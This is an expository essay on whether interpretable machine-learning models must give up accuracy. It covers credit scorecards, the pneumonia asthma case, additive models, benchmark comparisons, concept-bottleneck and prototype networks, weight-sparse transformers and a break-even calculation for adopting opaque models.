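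Suppose one model in 100,000 belongs to the Rashomon set, and the lender could write a million different scorecards. If the scorecards were a random sample of the larger class, about ten would be in the set. But simple models are not a random sample, so the argument requires that every model in the larger class has a simple model fairly close to it, and that the Rashomon set contains a region wide enough for at least one simple model to fall inside.

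The lender would then need enough data to find a good scorecard. Suppose at least one of m scorecards has an error rate within ε of R(h₀), the error rate of the best model in the larger class. If the lender chooses the scorecard ĥ with the fewest errors on n past loans, a standard bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(ĥ) ≤ R(h₀) + ε + 2√( [ln m + ln(2/δ)] / 2n )

For a million scorecards, 100,000 loans and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 1.9 percentage points. If ε is 1 point, the chosen scorecard's error rate is at most 2.9 points higher than that of the best complex model. The actual gap would probably be smaller, because the bound covers the worst case.

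Nobody can calculate the Rashomon ratio exactly for large classes of models, so Semenova and colleagues estimated it by sampling decision trees. They found that where the ratio was large, different algorithms tended to be about equally accurate. A lender can therefore train several kinds of model and treat similar accuracy as a sign that a simple model is worth looking for. In a 2023 follow-up, Semenova, Rudin and others argued that noisy outcomes tend to make the ratio larger. Loan default is a noisy outcome, since illness or redundancy can cause even a borrower with a strong application to default.

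### Objections to Rudin's argument

Crook and colleagues object that Rudin gives no general reason to expect large Rashomon sets, or to expect simple models within them. They also note that an accurate decision tree may be too large to follow. Even if a simple, accurate model exists, finding it may take too long. The bound above assumes that the lender can identify the best scorecard, but finding an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, and no fast general method is known for such problems.

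They think some fields contain "hidden patterns", meaning complex combinations of inputs that no simple model can capture. Their evidence comes mainly from images, language and games, where decades of work on hand-designed features produced weaker results than deep networks. This is much weaker evidence about tables, because people have usually already chosen the columns for their meaning.

Crook and colleagues propose adding development time as a third dimension of the trade-off. In a fixed time, a team may have to choose between accuracy and explainability, but with more time, it may be able to improve both. They also want the comparison to be fair, so if one team spends six months designing features for an interpretable model, another should have six months to investigate the black box. This is a reasonable correction to Rudin, although it leaves open how large the accuracy gap is for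 any given task.

### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for giving up accuracy comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues) recounts that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, the network's AUC was about 0.02 higher.

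A separate system that learned readable rules learned one that linked asthma to a lower risk of dying among patients with pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthmatic patients home would have withheld the care that had lowered their risk.

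The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern. The team could have corrected this, for example by removing the asthma column and retraining, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what other patterns of this kind it had learned. For instance, it might have rated pregnant women as low risk if they had also received intensive treatment. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that they could see and change.

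A higher AUC would not have revealed the danger, because asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care, so a model scored better if it rated them as low risk. Correcting the weight for asthma may therefore lower the measured AUC while making the model safer for deciding whom to send home.

About two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which has 14,199 patients and 46 features. They trained additive models, which represent each feature's effect as a curve that people can inspect. They also applied the same methods to a much larger dataset, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days:

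| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (small trees that each correct earlier errors) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On pneumonia, the last model's AUC was 0.014 higher than logistic regression's, which is most of the neural network's earlier lead of about 0.02. The test set contained only about 470 deaths, so each AUC has a standard error of about 0.01, and the smaller differences in the pneumonia column may be due to chance. The readmission test is more precise because it included over 100,000 patients. Caruana and colleagues did not run a new test on the dataset where the neural network had led by 0.09.

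The additive model also learned the asthma pattern, and its curves showed others that researchers on the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because patients with these conditions also got earlier or more intensive care. The curve for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120, which led the researchers to discover that the data contained no values in that range, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

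### How additive models work

A generalised additive model, or GAM, gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. With p as the predicted probability, and with terms for selected pairs of features, the model is

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = β₀ + Σ_j f_j(x_j) + Σ_(i,j) f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The left side is the log-odds, a transformation of the probability that can take any value. β₀ is a baseline, f_j is the curve for feature j, and f_ij is a two-way table or heat map for a pair of features. In logistic regression, every f_j is a straight line and there are no pair terms.

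Suppose the lender's baseline is −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk of default. An applicant gets +1.0 for a missed payment, +0.8 for their level of debt and −0.3 for the length of time in their job. The total is −0.7, or a risk of about 33%. The model calculates the risk by adding these contributions to the baseline, so the lender needs no separate explanation method, and a validator can see every value that each curve can take.

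*Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression* (2012) is a large-scale comparison of several ways to fit the curves. In the most common modern version, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), all the curves start flat. The program fits a very small decision tree to the current errors using only the first feature, then adds a fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It does the same for each of the other features in turn and repeats the cycle many times. Because each tree uses only one feature, all the trees for a feature add up to a single curve.

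The program then looks for pairs of features that explain the remaining errors. The pneumonia data had 1,035 possible pairs, and the model used ten. One pair was age and cancer. Risk generally rose with age, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

Staff can edit the model by deleting or redrawing a curve, but part of the effect may remain if another feature carries some of the same information. For example, the pneumonia data also recorded wheezing, so deleting the asthma curve could leave part of the pattern in place. The curves describe the model exactly, but the patterns they show are associations in the data, and it took medical knowledge to recognise that the asthma curve was dangerous.

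A GAM without pair terms can still capture some interactions. The earlier applicant's predicted risk was 0.10 with neither a missed payment nor heavy debt, 0.20 with only a missed payment, 0.30 with only heavy debt and 0.60 with both. Adding the separate effects as probabilities gives 0.40 for both, but adding them as log-odds gives 0.49. The change of scale accounts for nearly half of the interaction, and a pair term could account for the rest. Patterns that depend on three or more features at once are harder for a GAM to capture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise concludes that additive models lose accuracy where such patterns dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data.

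### Recent comparisons

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets, in 68,500 training runs. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on such data. This rules out a trade-off that holds on every dataset, but a black box could still be better on many of them. They first released the study in September 2024, so it does not cover newer black boxes.

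*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) reports results averaged across 24 real datasets. LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, had a mean AUC of 0.9094, only slightly higher than the EBM's 0.9080.

Selbæk and Hammer found a larger gap on eight classification datasets. The average AUC was 0.917 for four kinds of black box, 0.900 for an additive model and 0.883 for a linear one. Allowing curves instead of straight lines therefore closed half the gap between the linear model and the black boxes. They attribute the rest to interactions, which their additive model could not represent because it had no pair terms. They also prove that when features are independent, the best additive approximation to a model loses exactly the share of the model's variance that comes from interactions.

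*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that interpretable models are consistently less accurate. It selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated each model by how often it beat the others. When each model was tuned and several versions of it were combined, the EBM scored 1292, LightGBM 1532 and the neural network RealMLP 1569. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning, so LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets.

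This is compatible with Krishnamoorthy's tiny average gap, because the rating counts wins and ignores their size. A model that always lost by 0.001 would have a very poor rating. *TabArena* also includes tasks in which models predict a quantity or choose among several categories, and the gap may be larger there.

The gap also depends heavily on which interpretable model is used in the comparison. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods, but no black boxes, on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, clearly beat linear models at predicting quantities. For yes-or-no predictions, the EBM had a slight advantage, but the ranking of most other methods changed from one dataset to the next, so a lender could not have picked the best method in advance.

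Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, used only logistic regression and decision trees as their existing interpretable models. They measured macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each category and then averages across categories; 1 is perfect. The table compares the better of the two interpretable models with XGBoost, another boosted-tree program:

| Task | Rows | Better interpretable model | XGBoost | Gap |
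|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 1,000 | 0.701 | 0.716 | 0.015 |
| Customers leaving a bank | 10,000 | 0.735 | 0.750 | 0.015 |
| Income above a threshold | 48,842 | 0.787 | 0.815 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.932 | 0.974 | 0.042 |
| Type of forest | 581,012 | 0.844 | 0.942 | 0.098 |
| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.448 | 0.638 | 0.190 |

On the credit data, logistic regression beat both a random forest (0.657) and an ordinary neural network (0.693). High estimation error on 1,000 rows could explain this. The gap is much larger on the forest data, which have enough rows for a complex model to learn fine detail. It is largest on the gesture data, where the columns are movement measurements that mean little individually. An additive model might have narrowed some of these gaps, but Elhadri and colleagues did not test one.

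Elhadri and colleagues' own model, XNNTAB, scored 0.634 on the gesture data, almost as high as XGBoost. XNNTAB is a neural network. A sparse autoencoder separates its internal features, and another program then describes each feature with a short rule. But they acknowledge that these rules are post hoc and incomplete. One rule for the income data covered only 24% of the cases that strongly activated its feature. XNNTAB therefore lacks the exact explanation that a scorecard or an additive model provides.

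### When the gap is small

These results suggest that the accuracy gap is usually small when the columns are meaningful, the outcome is noisy, most features affect the outcome separately or in pairs, and the interpretable model can fit curves. Credit scoring often meets these conditions. The gap tends to grow when the columns are raw measurements, the dataset is very large, or the outcome depends on many features acting together.

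The lender cannot work out the value of a black box on its own data from an average over other datasets. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. Suppose that, with the same number of approvals, a boosted-tree model would prevent 20 more defaults a year than an EBM. At £6,000 per default, it would save £120,000 a year, which the lender could compare with the extra cost of testing and monitoring a black box. If it prevented only two more defaults, it would save £12,000, and the EBM would probably be the better choice.

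### How interpretability is measured

The size of the gap also depends on what counts as interpretable. If every additive model counts, so does the readmission model, although its 4,456 terms are far more than anyone could review as a whole. Caruana and colleagues explained single predictions by showing the six terms that added most to a patient's risk. This may be enough for a doctor treating one patient, but a validator looking for another asthma pattern would have to examine thousands of curves.

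Another approach is to count a model's components. Billa and colleagues counted the non-zero terms in linear models and the nodes in trees, and limited trees to a depth of six, which still allows 64 final branches. They found that a method that searches for the smallest accurate tree was nearly as accurate as the ordinary method and produced fewer nodes, but took about 100 times as long to train. This supports Crook and colleagues' point about time. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas instead measure how many features a model uses, how many interactions it has and how many effects change direction. An example of the last is a default risk that first falls and then rises with income.

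Stricter limits on model size usually reduce accuracy more. Krishnamoorthy also tested compact models with 14 to 28 times fewer components than boosted trees. Their mean AUC was 0.006 to 0.014 below that of the boosted trees, several times the EBM's gap of 0.0014. A reader who counts any additive model as interpretable could conclude that interpretability barely reduces accuracy, while one who wants a short list of components would find a modest reduction.

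A model's type and size don't directly show whether people understand it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), with 3,800 participants who used linear models to estimate apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a model with two features were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its accurate estimates more often. People who could see any model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail distracted them.

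A lender that wants interpretability to control risk needs to test whether its validators can find faults in the model. It could plant several errors in a copy of the model, such as a curve on which missed payments lower the predicted risk, and count how many the validators catch. Repeating the test with a black box and its post hoc explanations would show how much the interpretable model helps them.

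## Accuracy and interpretability in deep networks

The lender's additive model is readable because every column in its data already means something. Income, for example, has its own curve that a validator can inspect. Pictures, sound and text have no such columns. A small chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 brightness values, many of which change if the patient stands a centimetre to the left, even though the diagnosis stays the same. A second of speech may be 16,000 readings of air pressure. A sentence is a list of tokens, and a token such as "bank" has different meanings near "river" and "loan".

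An additive model of single pixels cannot even detect an edge. Two neighbouring pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), form an edge when they differ. The model's score is f₁(first pixel) + f₂(second pixel). The scores of the two possible edges add up to f₁(0) + f₂(1) + f₁(1) + f₂(0), and so do the scores of the two non-edges, so the model cannot score both edges above both non-edges. A term for the pair would solve this, but the X-ray has about 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, and signs of pneumonia involve far more than two pixels at a time.

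A deep network builds its own features, layer by layer, from edges up to larger shapes. These features make it accurate but are hard for people to interpret. Several designs therefore force a network to use features that a person can name, look at or trace.

### Three kinds of cost

A restricted network may be less accurate than an ordinary one trained on the same data with the same amount of computing. It may match the ordinary network but need more computing, or it may need extra labels from people. Discussions of the trade-off often treat these drawbacks as one, although they affect different people. Patients and borrowers suffer from the extra errors, the developer pays for the computing, and labelling takes up the time of experts, who may be scarce.

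Making a network larger or training it longer usually reduces its errors, so extra computation can partly make up for lost accuracy. Researchers can therefore report the same result as a loss of accuracy with the same computation, or as the extra computation needed to reach the same accuracy.

### Concept bottlenecks

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues made image networks work in two stages. The first stage turns a picture x into values for named concepts, c = φ(x), such as 0.95 for "red wing". The second predicts the answer from those values alone, y = ψ(c), often as a weighted sum. Training needs a label for the answer and a label for every concept, and it reduces the errors on both. Koh and colleagues tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts, and on knee X-rays, with ten:

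| Network | Accuracy on bird species | Typical error on knee arthritis, in grades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.7% | 0.443 |
| Bottleneck, both stages trained together | 80.1% | 0.418 |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 76.0% | 0.435 |

The bottleneck reduced accuracy on birds by 2.6 or 6.7 percentage points but did not reduce it on knees. This is probably because doctors define the knee grade by features such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, which were among the concepts. The design also lets a doctor correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. When the researchers supplied the true values of two knee concepts, the typical error fell to about 0.3.

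The concept values can encode information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem called leakage. Suppose the first stage gives "red wing" a value of 0.90 for one species and 0.95 for another, although both have entirely red wings. The second stage can then separate the species by checking whether the value exceeds 0.925. A reader sees only "red wing" and does not learn what distinguished the two species. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. The model's arithmetic for that concept would be correct, but a reader relying on its label could miss a possible source of discrimination.

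Training both stages together encourages leakage, because correcting errors in the final answer also changes the concept values. Some of the 4.1 points that joint training recovered on birds may have come from leakage. But separate training also has a disadvantage, because the second stage learns from perfect concept values and then receives imperfect ones.

Labelling can take the most work. The bird dataset has 11,788 photographs and 312 yes-or-no attributes, so it needed about 3.7 million answers from crowd workers. If a hospital wanted ten concepts labelled for each of 10,000 X-rays, and a radiologist took ten seconds per label, the work would take about 280 hours. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) avoided manual labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and a second model, trained to match pictures with text, score them. On ImageNet,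 a standard set of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, this design reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary network, and it depends on two additional opaque models.

The lender can use the same idea without training a new network. Its agent could extract facts the lender has listed, such as monthly income and the number of missed payments, from a bank statement and pass only those to the additive model. Staff could check each fact against the statement and use the model's curves to see how it affected the decision. The model would not use anything else in the statement, which might reduce accuracy somewhat.

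### Prototype networks

A prototype network compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it has already seen. The best-known version, ProtoPNet, comes from *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary image layers first convert a photograph into a grid of 49 patches, each described by a list of numbers. The network stores ten prototypes for each bird species, 2,000 in all, in the same form. For each prototype, it finds the most similar patch, where the similarity at distance d is

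log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

and ε is a tiny constant. This is large when the patch and the prototype nearly coincide and close to zero when they are far apart. A weighted sum of the similarities gives each species its score. During training, the program periodically replaces every prototype with the nearest real patch from a training photograph, so that people can look at it. The network can then support its answer with a picture of, say, the red patch on a known bird's head.

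ProtoPNet needs only the species names as labels. The loss of accuracy depended on the underlying network. With DenseNet-121, ProtoPNet identified 80.2% of the birds, compared with 80.5% for the ordinary version of the network. With ResNet-152, the figures were 78.0% and 81.5%. With the older VGG-16, ProtoPNet did better than the ordinary version. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but tripled the computing and the number of prototypes to inspect.

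The weak point of prototype explanations is how the network measures similarity. It calculates the distance between lists of numbers produced by deep layers that nobody can read. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) showed that JPEG compression, or noise that people barely notice, could change the similarities considerably. Someone who sees two red patches side by side may assume that the network matched the colour when it matched something else, because a prototype shows what the network compared but not which features made the two similar.

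### Adding up small patches

BagNets, which Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, are modified versions of the image network ResNet-50 in which each final feature depends on only one small square of the photograph. The network gives each square a score for every category and averages the scores over all the squares, ignoring their positions. A map of the scores therefore shows exactly how much each square contributed to the prediction, unlike the saliency maps that people compute afterwards for ordinary networks.

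On ImageNet, Brendel and Bethge counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's top five:

| Network | Size of square | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.5% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | No such limit | About 93% |

The largest BagNet lost about five points of accuracy. It was also slower, processing 155 images a second against 570 for ResNet-50, because it keeps a finer grid. Larger squares improve accuracy but make the map less precise, and at 224 × 224 pixels the map would be a single square.

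The maps showed that BagNets often recognised the tench, a fish, by human fingers, because many of the training photographs show anglers holding their catch. A BagNet trained on the chest X-rays might similarly have drawn most of its evidence from the metal marker in the corner, and a validator would have noticed this on the map. But a high-scoring square over the lung would be as ambiguous as a bright patch on a saliency map.

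### A counter-case from brain-machine interfaces

People often prefer a readable model because they expect it to fail less badly in unfamiliar conditions. Cubillos, Revach and colleagues (2024) tested this expectation in *Exploring the trade-off between deep-learning and explainable models for brain-machine interfaces*. They implanted electrodes in two monkeys and compared decoders, which are programs that convert brain activity into finger movements on a screen. Similar decoders could let a paralysed person control a robotic arm, and a sudden wrong movement of the arm could cause injury.

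The traditional choice is the Kalman filter, which blends two predictions. One comes from a simple model of how fingers move and the other from the brain signals. For a single quantity, the idea is

estimate = (1 − k) × prediction from movement + k × prediction from brain signals

where k is the filter's trust in the brain signals. In an ordinary Kalman filter, k soon settles at a fixed value. KalmanNet, a hybrid, keeps the formula but uses small neural networks to choose the trust afresh every 50 milliseconds. Cubillos and colleagues also tested an LSTM, a purely neural decoder with a memory.

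On recorded data, KalmanNet predicted finger velocity about as well as the LSTM and better than the Kalman filter. In live control, the monkey reached the target in 97% of trials with KalmanNet and 90% with the LSTM, although successful trials took longer with KalmanNet. The live comparison is limited evidence because it involved one monkey and only one day with the LSTM.

The readable part of KalmanNet also showed that it gave the brain signals more weight during fast movements and less when the fingers had to stop. The researchers built the same pattern into an ordinary Kalman filter, which then predicted velocity as well as KalmanNet did. But that filter needed the true velocity in advance, so it could not control anything in real time.

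The researchers then tested the decoders under two kinds of unfamiliar conditions. In one, they added bursts of noise 100 times as large as the normal variation in the signal, like those a loose connection might cause. In the other, they bent the monkey's wrist and attached a spring to the fingers.

| Decoder | Error in velocity after extreme noise | Increase in error after the change of task |
|---|---|---|
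| Kalman filter | Roughly 100 times normal | 8% |
| KalmanNet | About 4,300 times normal | 44% |
| LSTM | About twice normal | 50% |

The black box was by far the safest under noise, and the hybrid was the worst. The Kalman filter coped best with the new task in relative terms, but its error there was still the highest. Readability did help in one respect, because an engineer who can see that the filter's estimate grows in proportion to its input can foresee the problem with noise and cap the signal before it reaches the filter. But an engineer who assumed that a readable decoder was safe, and skipped the noise test, would have chosen one that handled noise much worse than the black box.

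### Running a model on reconstructed features

The features that a sparse autoencoder extracts only approximate a network's activations. Researchers can measure what the features omit by replacing the activations with a reconstruction built from the features and seeing how much worse the network predicts.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (OpenAI, 2024) reconstructed GPT-4's internal activations from 16 million more interpretable features. When the model ran on these reconstructions, its predictions were about as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the compute. A company that ran only this interpretable version of GPT-4 would therefore lose the improvement gained from the other nine-tenths of the training compute.

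The loss can be much smaller if the rest of the network adapts. When Elhadri and colleagues built XNNTAB, they retrained its final layer on the reconstructed activations. Its scores on seven datasets ranged from 0.001 below the original network's to 0.008 above. These were small networks trained on tables, so the result is weak evidence about language models. The explanations used an average of about three features for predictions about spam and 115 for predictions about a type of forest.

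### Weight-sparse transformers

A developer can train a network with too few connections to become tangled, instead of untangling a finished one. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the models on Python code, and after each training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually tightened the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They also let only about one in four units be active at once.

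To measure readability, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do it when all units outside the circuit were fixed at their average values. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They then counted the connections in each circuit and took the geometric mean over the tasks. Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

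OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes a circuit for quotation marks that has nine connections. One unit detects any opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, then finds the opening mark and carries its type to the end. In two checks on this result, the circuit still worked when the rest of the model was removed, and the model failed when the nine connections were deleted.

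Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. The model made the predicted mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Validators hope a readable model will let them find faults like this by inspection and then confirm them with a test.

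The evidence has limits. Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. Fixing units at their averages is also a weaker test than replacing them with the varied values they take in practice. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the evidence to single weights, reporting that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in weight-sparse models have an explanation of their own, far more than in ordinary models. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

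If the size of a model is fixed, there is a trade-off between capability and interpretability. Setting more weights to zero shrinks the circuits but makes the model worse at predicting code. Both can improve if the developer adds units while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same, because each unit then has fewer connections and training can place them in more ways.

This improvement requires much more computing. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Hardware is part of the reason. An H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second in the units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the units that can skip scattered zeros. Better software could narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues argue that sparse models of this kind can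 never be as efficient as ordinary ones. They also had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still listed both problems.

### Language models built on named concepts

Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs, applies the concept bottleneck to text. Madsen and colleagues first built a library of over 33,000 concepts and trained a program to mark which ones occur in each passage of the training data. An ordinary transformer then reads the text and produces a list of numbers, and a concept layer rewrites that list as a sum of three parts: named concepts, unnamed concepts that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The score of each possible token y is a weighted sum of the result, so it divides exactly:

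score(y) = Σ_c φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c, named or unnamed, and ρ(y) is the contribution of the remainder. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one token.

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876, which is easy to misread. It is the combined contribution of named and unnamed concepts, divided by the total of those two and a remainder. If the named concepts contributed 1 unit, the unnamed ones 6 and the remainder 1, the measure would be 7/8, or 0.875, although named concepts supplied only an eighth of the total. Removing the remainder would automatically raise the measure to 1. The researchers tried this, but the model lost too much ability, so they kept the remainder.

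The exact division also covers only the last step. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand the whole model, and the transformer that determines which concepts are active is as opaque as any other. If Steerling-8B refused a loan and "financial hardship" contributed most, the lender would still not know which entries in the bank statement had activated that concept. Separate methods estimate which entries did, with the usual uncertainties.

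On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Steerling-8B scored 46.4%, while the four strongest of the others scored between 63% and 66%. These comparisons cannot isolate any accuracy lost because of the concepts, since the models also differ in their data and training methods. Steerling-8B also generates text differently, filling in blocks of hidden words instead of always writing from left to right.

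Madsen and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training much smaller models on the same data, with and without the concept layer. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as computing increases. The trend is less certain than this suggests, because the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B, and so affects the smallest models most. As Madsen and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The experiments are good evidence against a rapidly growing performance loss within the range they cover, but they are not precise enough to predict the loss in a model 100 times larger.

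### The scale of leading models

Nobody has shown any of these designs at the scale of the leading models. Steerling-8B is the largest example here, and its training took about 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020. Each design faces a different obstacle.

The obstacle to weight-sparse models is the amount of computing power they need. If an ordinary model cost £50 million to train, a sparse one of equal ability would cost at least £5 billion on the present estimate, and each answer would also cost at least 100 times as much. Gao and colleagues accept that they cannot build a leading model this way, and hope instead to build one at the level of GPT-3 for research.

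Concept layers need little extra computing in a large model. They raised the number of parameters in the tiny language models of *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) from 4.2 million to between 4.9 and 9.8 million, but Madsen and colleagues expect their share of the parameters to fall below 1% in the largest models. People could not label the 11.1 billion passages in Steerling-8B's training data by hand, because at ten seconds each this would take about 18,000 working years. A program has to label them, so the names of the concepts are only as reliable as that program. The loss of accuracy at large scale is unknown, and measuring it would require two large models trained on the same data with the same computing, one with the concept layer and one without.

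A developer could also limit the trade-off by making only part of a model's behaviour interpretable. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a quotation mark from double to single and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect. They suggest training such a sparse model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as those in which a model might deceive its users.

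## When regulators and users accept a model that cannot be explained

People cannot fully follow how any leading language model works, so an organisation that uses one has to accept some opacity. With smaller models, organisations have to decide whether to accept opacity whenever the interpretable alternative is less accurate. Whether to accept an unexplained model depends on how good the evidence from testing is, how much harm a hidden fault could do, and how soon someone would find it.

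### Tested accuracy or a readable model

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can fully explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain, and researchers still do not know exactly how lithium helps people with bipolar disorder. He concluded that when knowledge of causes is incomplete, being able to produce and verify good results can matter more than being able to explain them.

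A plausible explanation can also mislead. Certain irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppress them. A randomised trial published in 1991 tested two of these drugs. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took either drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo.

Rudin, whose technical case for interpretable models mainly concerned tabular data, drew the opposite conclusion for high-stakes decisions. In her 2019 article, she proposed that nobody should use a black box for certain of these decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. As a weaker alternative, she suggested requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task, which would put the burden of proof on the developer.

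Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in a 2021 article on health care that current explanation methods cannot reliably justify a decision about an individual patient. They share Rudin's distrust of post hoc explanations, but their remedy is to validate the model thoroughly on varied groups of patients. They still consider explanations useful to developers looking for faults.

London's and Rudin's positions conflict only when an interpretable model is usable but somewhat less accurate than the black box. London's argument gives no reason to prefer a black box if an interpretable model is just as accurate. When no interpretable model comes close, as is often the case with images, Rudin's rule does not forbid the black box.

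London's argument is also weaker for most AI models than for drugs. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas developers usually test a model's predictions on old records. The pneumonia models that rated asthmatic patients as low risk passed that kind of test, but a trial in which some hospitals followed the models' advice could have exposed the danger. London's argument therefore supports relying on trials of a model in use much more than on a high AUC. A supplier may also replace a language model every few months, whereas aspirin remains the same molecule.

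### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a bank makes 100,000 decisions a year, and each wrong decision costs €1,000. An opaque model is 2 percentage points more accurate than a readable one, so it saves

0.02 × 100,000 × €1,000 = €2 million a year

Either model might develop a hidden fault that adds 5 points of error, or about €417,000 a month. The bank would find the fault after 12 months in the opaque model and after two in the readable one. The extra ten months would cost

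0.05 × 100,000 × €1,000 × 10/12 ≈ €4.17 million

If both models have the same yearly chance p of such a fault, the opaque model is the better choice when 4.17p is less than 2, which means when p is below about 48%. More generally, with an accuracy gain of g points, a fault of f points, and T_o and T_r months to find it in the opaque and readable models, the break-even chance is

p* = 12g / [ f (T_o − T_r) ]

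The number of decisions and the cost of an error cancel out, as long as every error costs the same. The other assumptions matter a great deal:

| Change to the example | Break-even chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| No change | 48% |
| The accuracy gain is 0.2 points | 4.8% |
| Each error caused by the fault costs €10,000 | 4.8% |
| Validators find the fault in the readable model before release | 40% |
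| Monitoring finds the fault in the opaque model after six months | None: the opaque model is better even with one fault every year |

The last row supports Ghassemi and her colleagues, because better monitoring can partly compensate for a model being hard to read. The second row supports Rudin, since a gain of 0.2 points is realistic for many tabular tasks. It is also an assumption that the bank would find a fault sooner in a readable model. In the experiment with apartment prices, people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing its large mistakes.

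The hardest number to estimate is p. A bank with a new kind of model has no record of past faults to count, and its developers have a reason to guess low. The calculation also adds up losses that fall on different people. If the extra accuracy prevents defaults, the bank keeps the savings, but if the fault leads the bank to wrongly refuse people loans, they suffer most of the harm. A bank that counts only its own losses will therefore accept an opaque model too readily.

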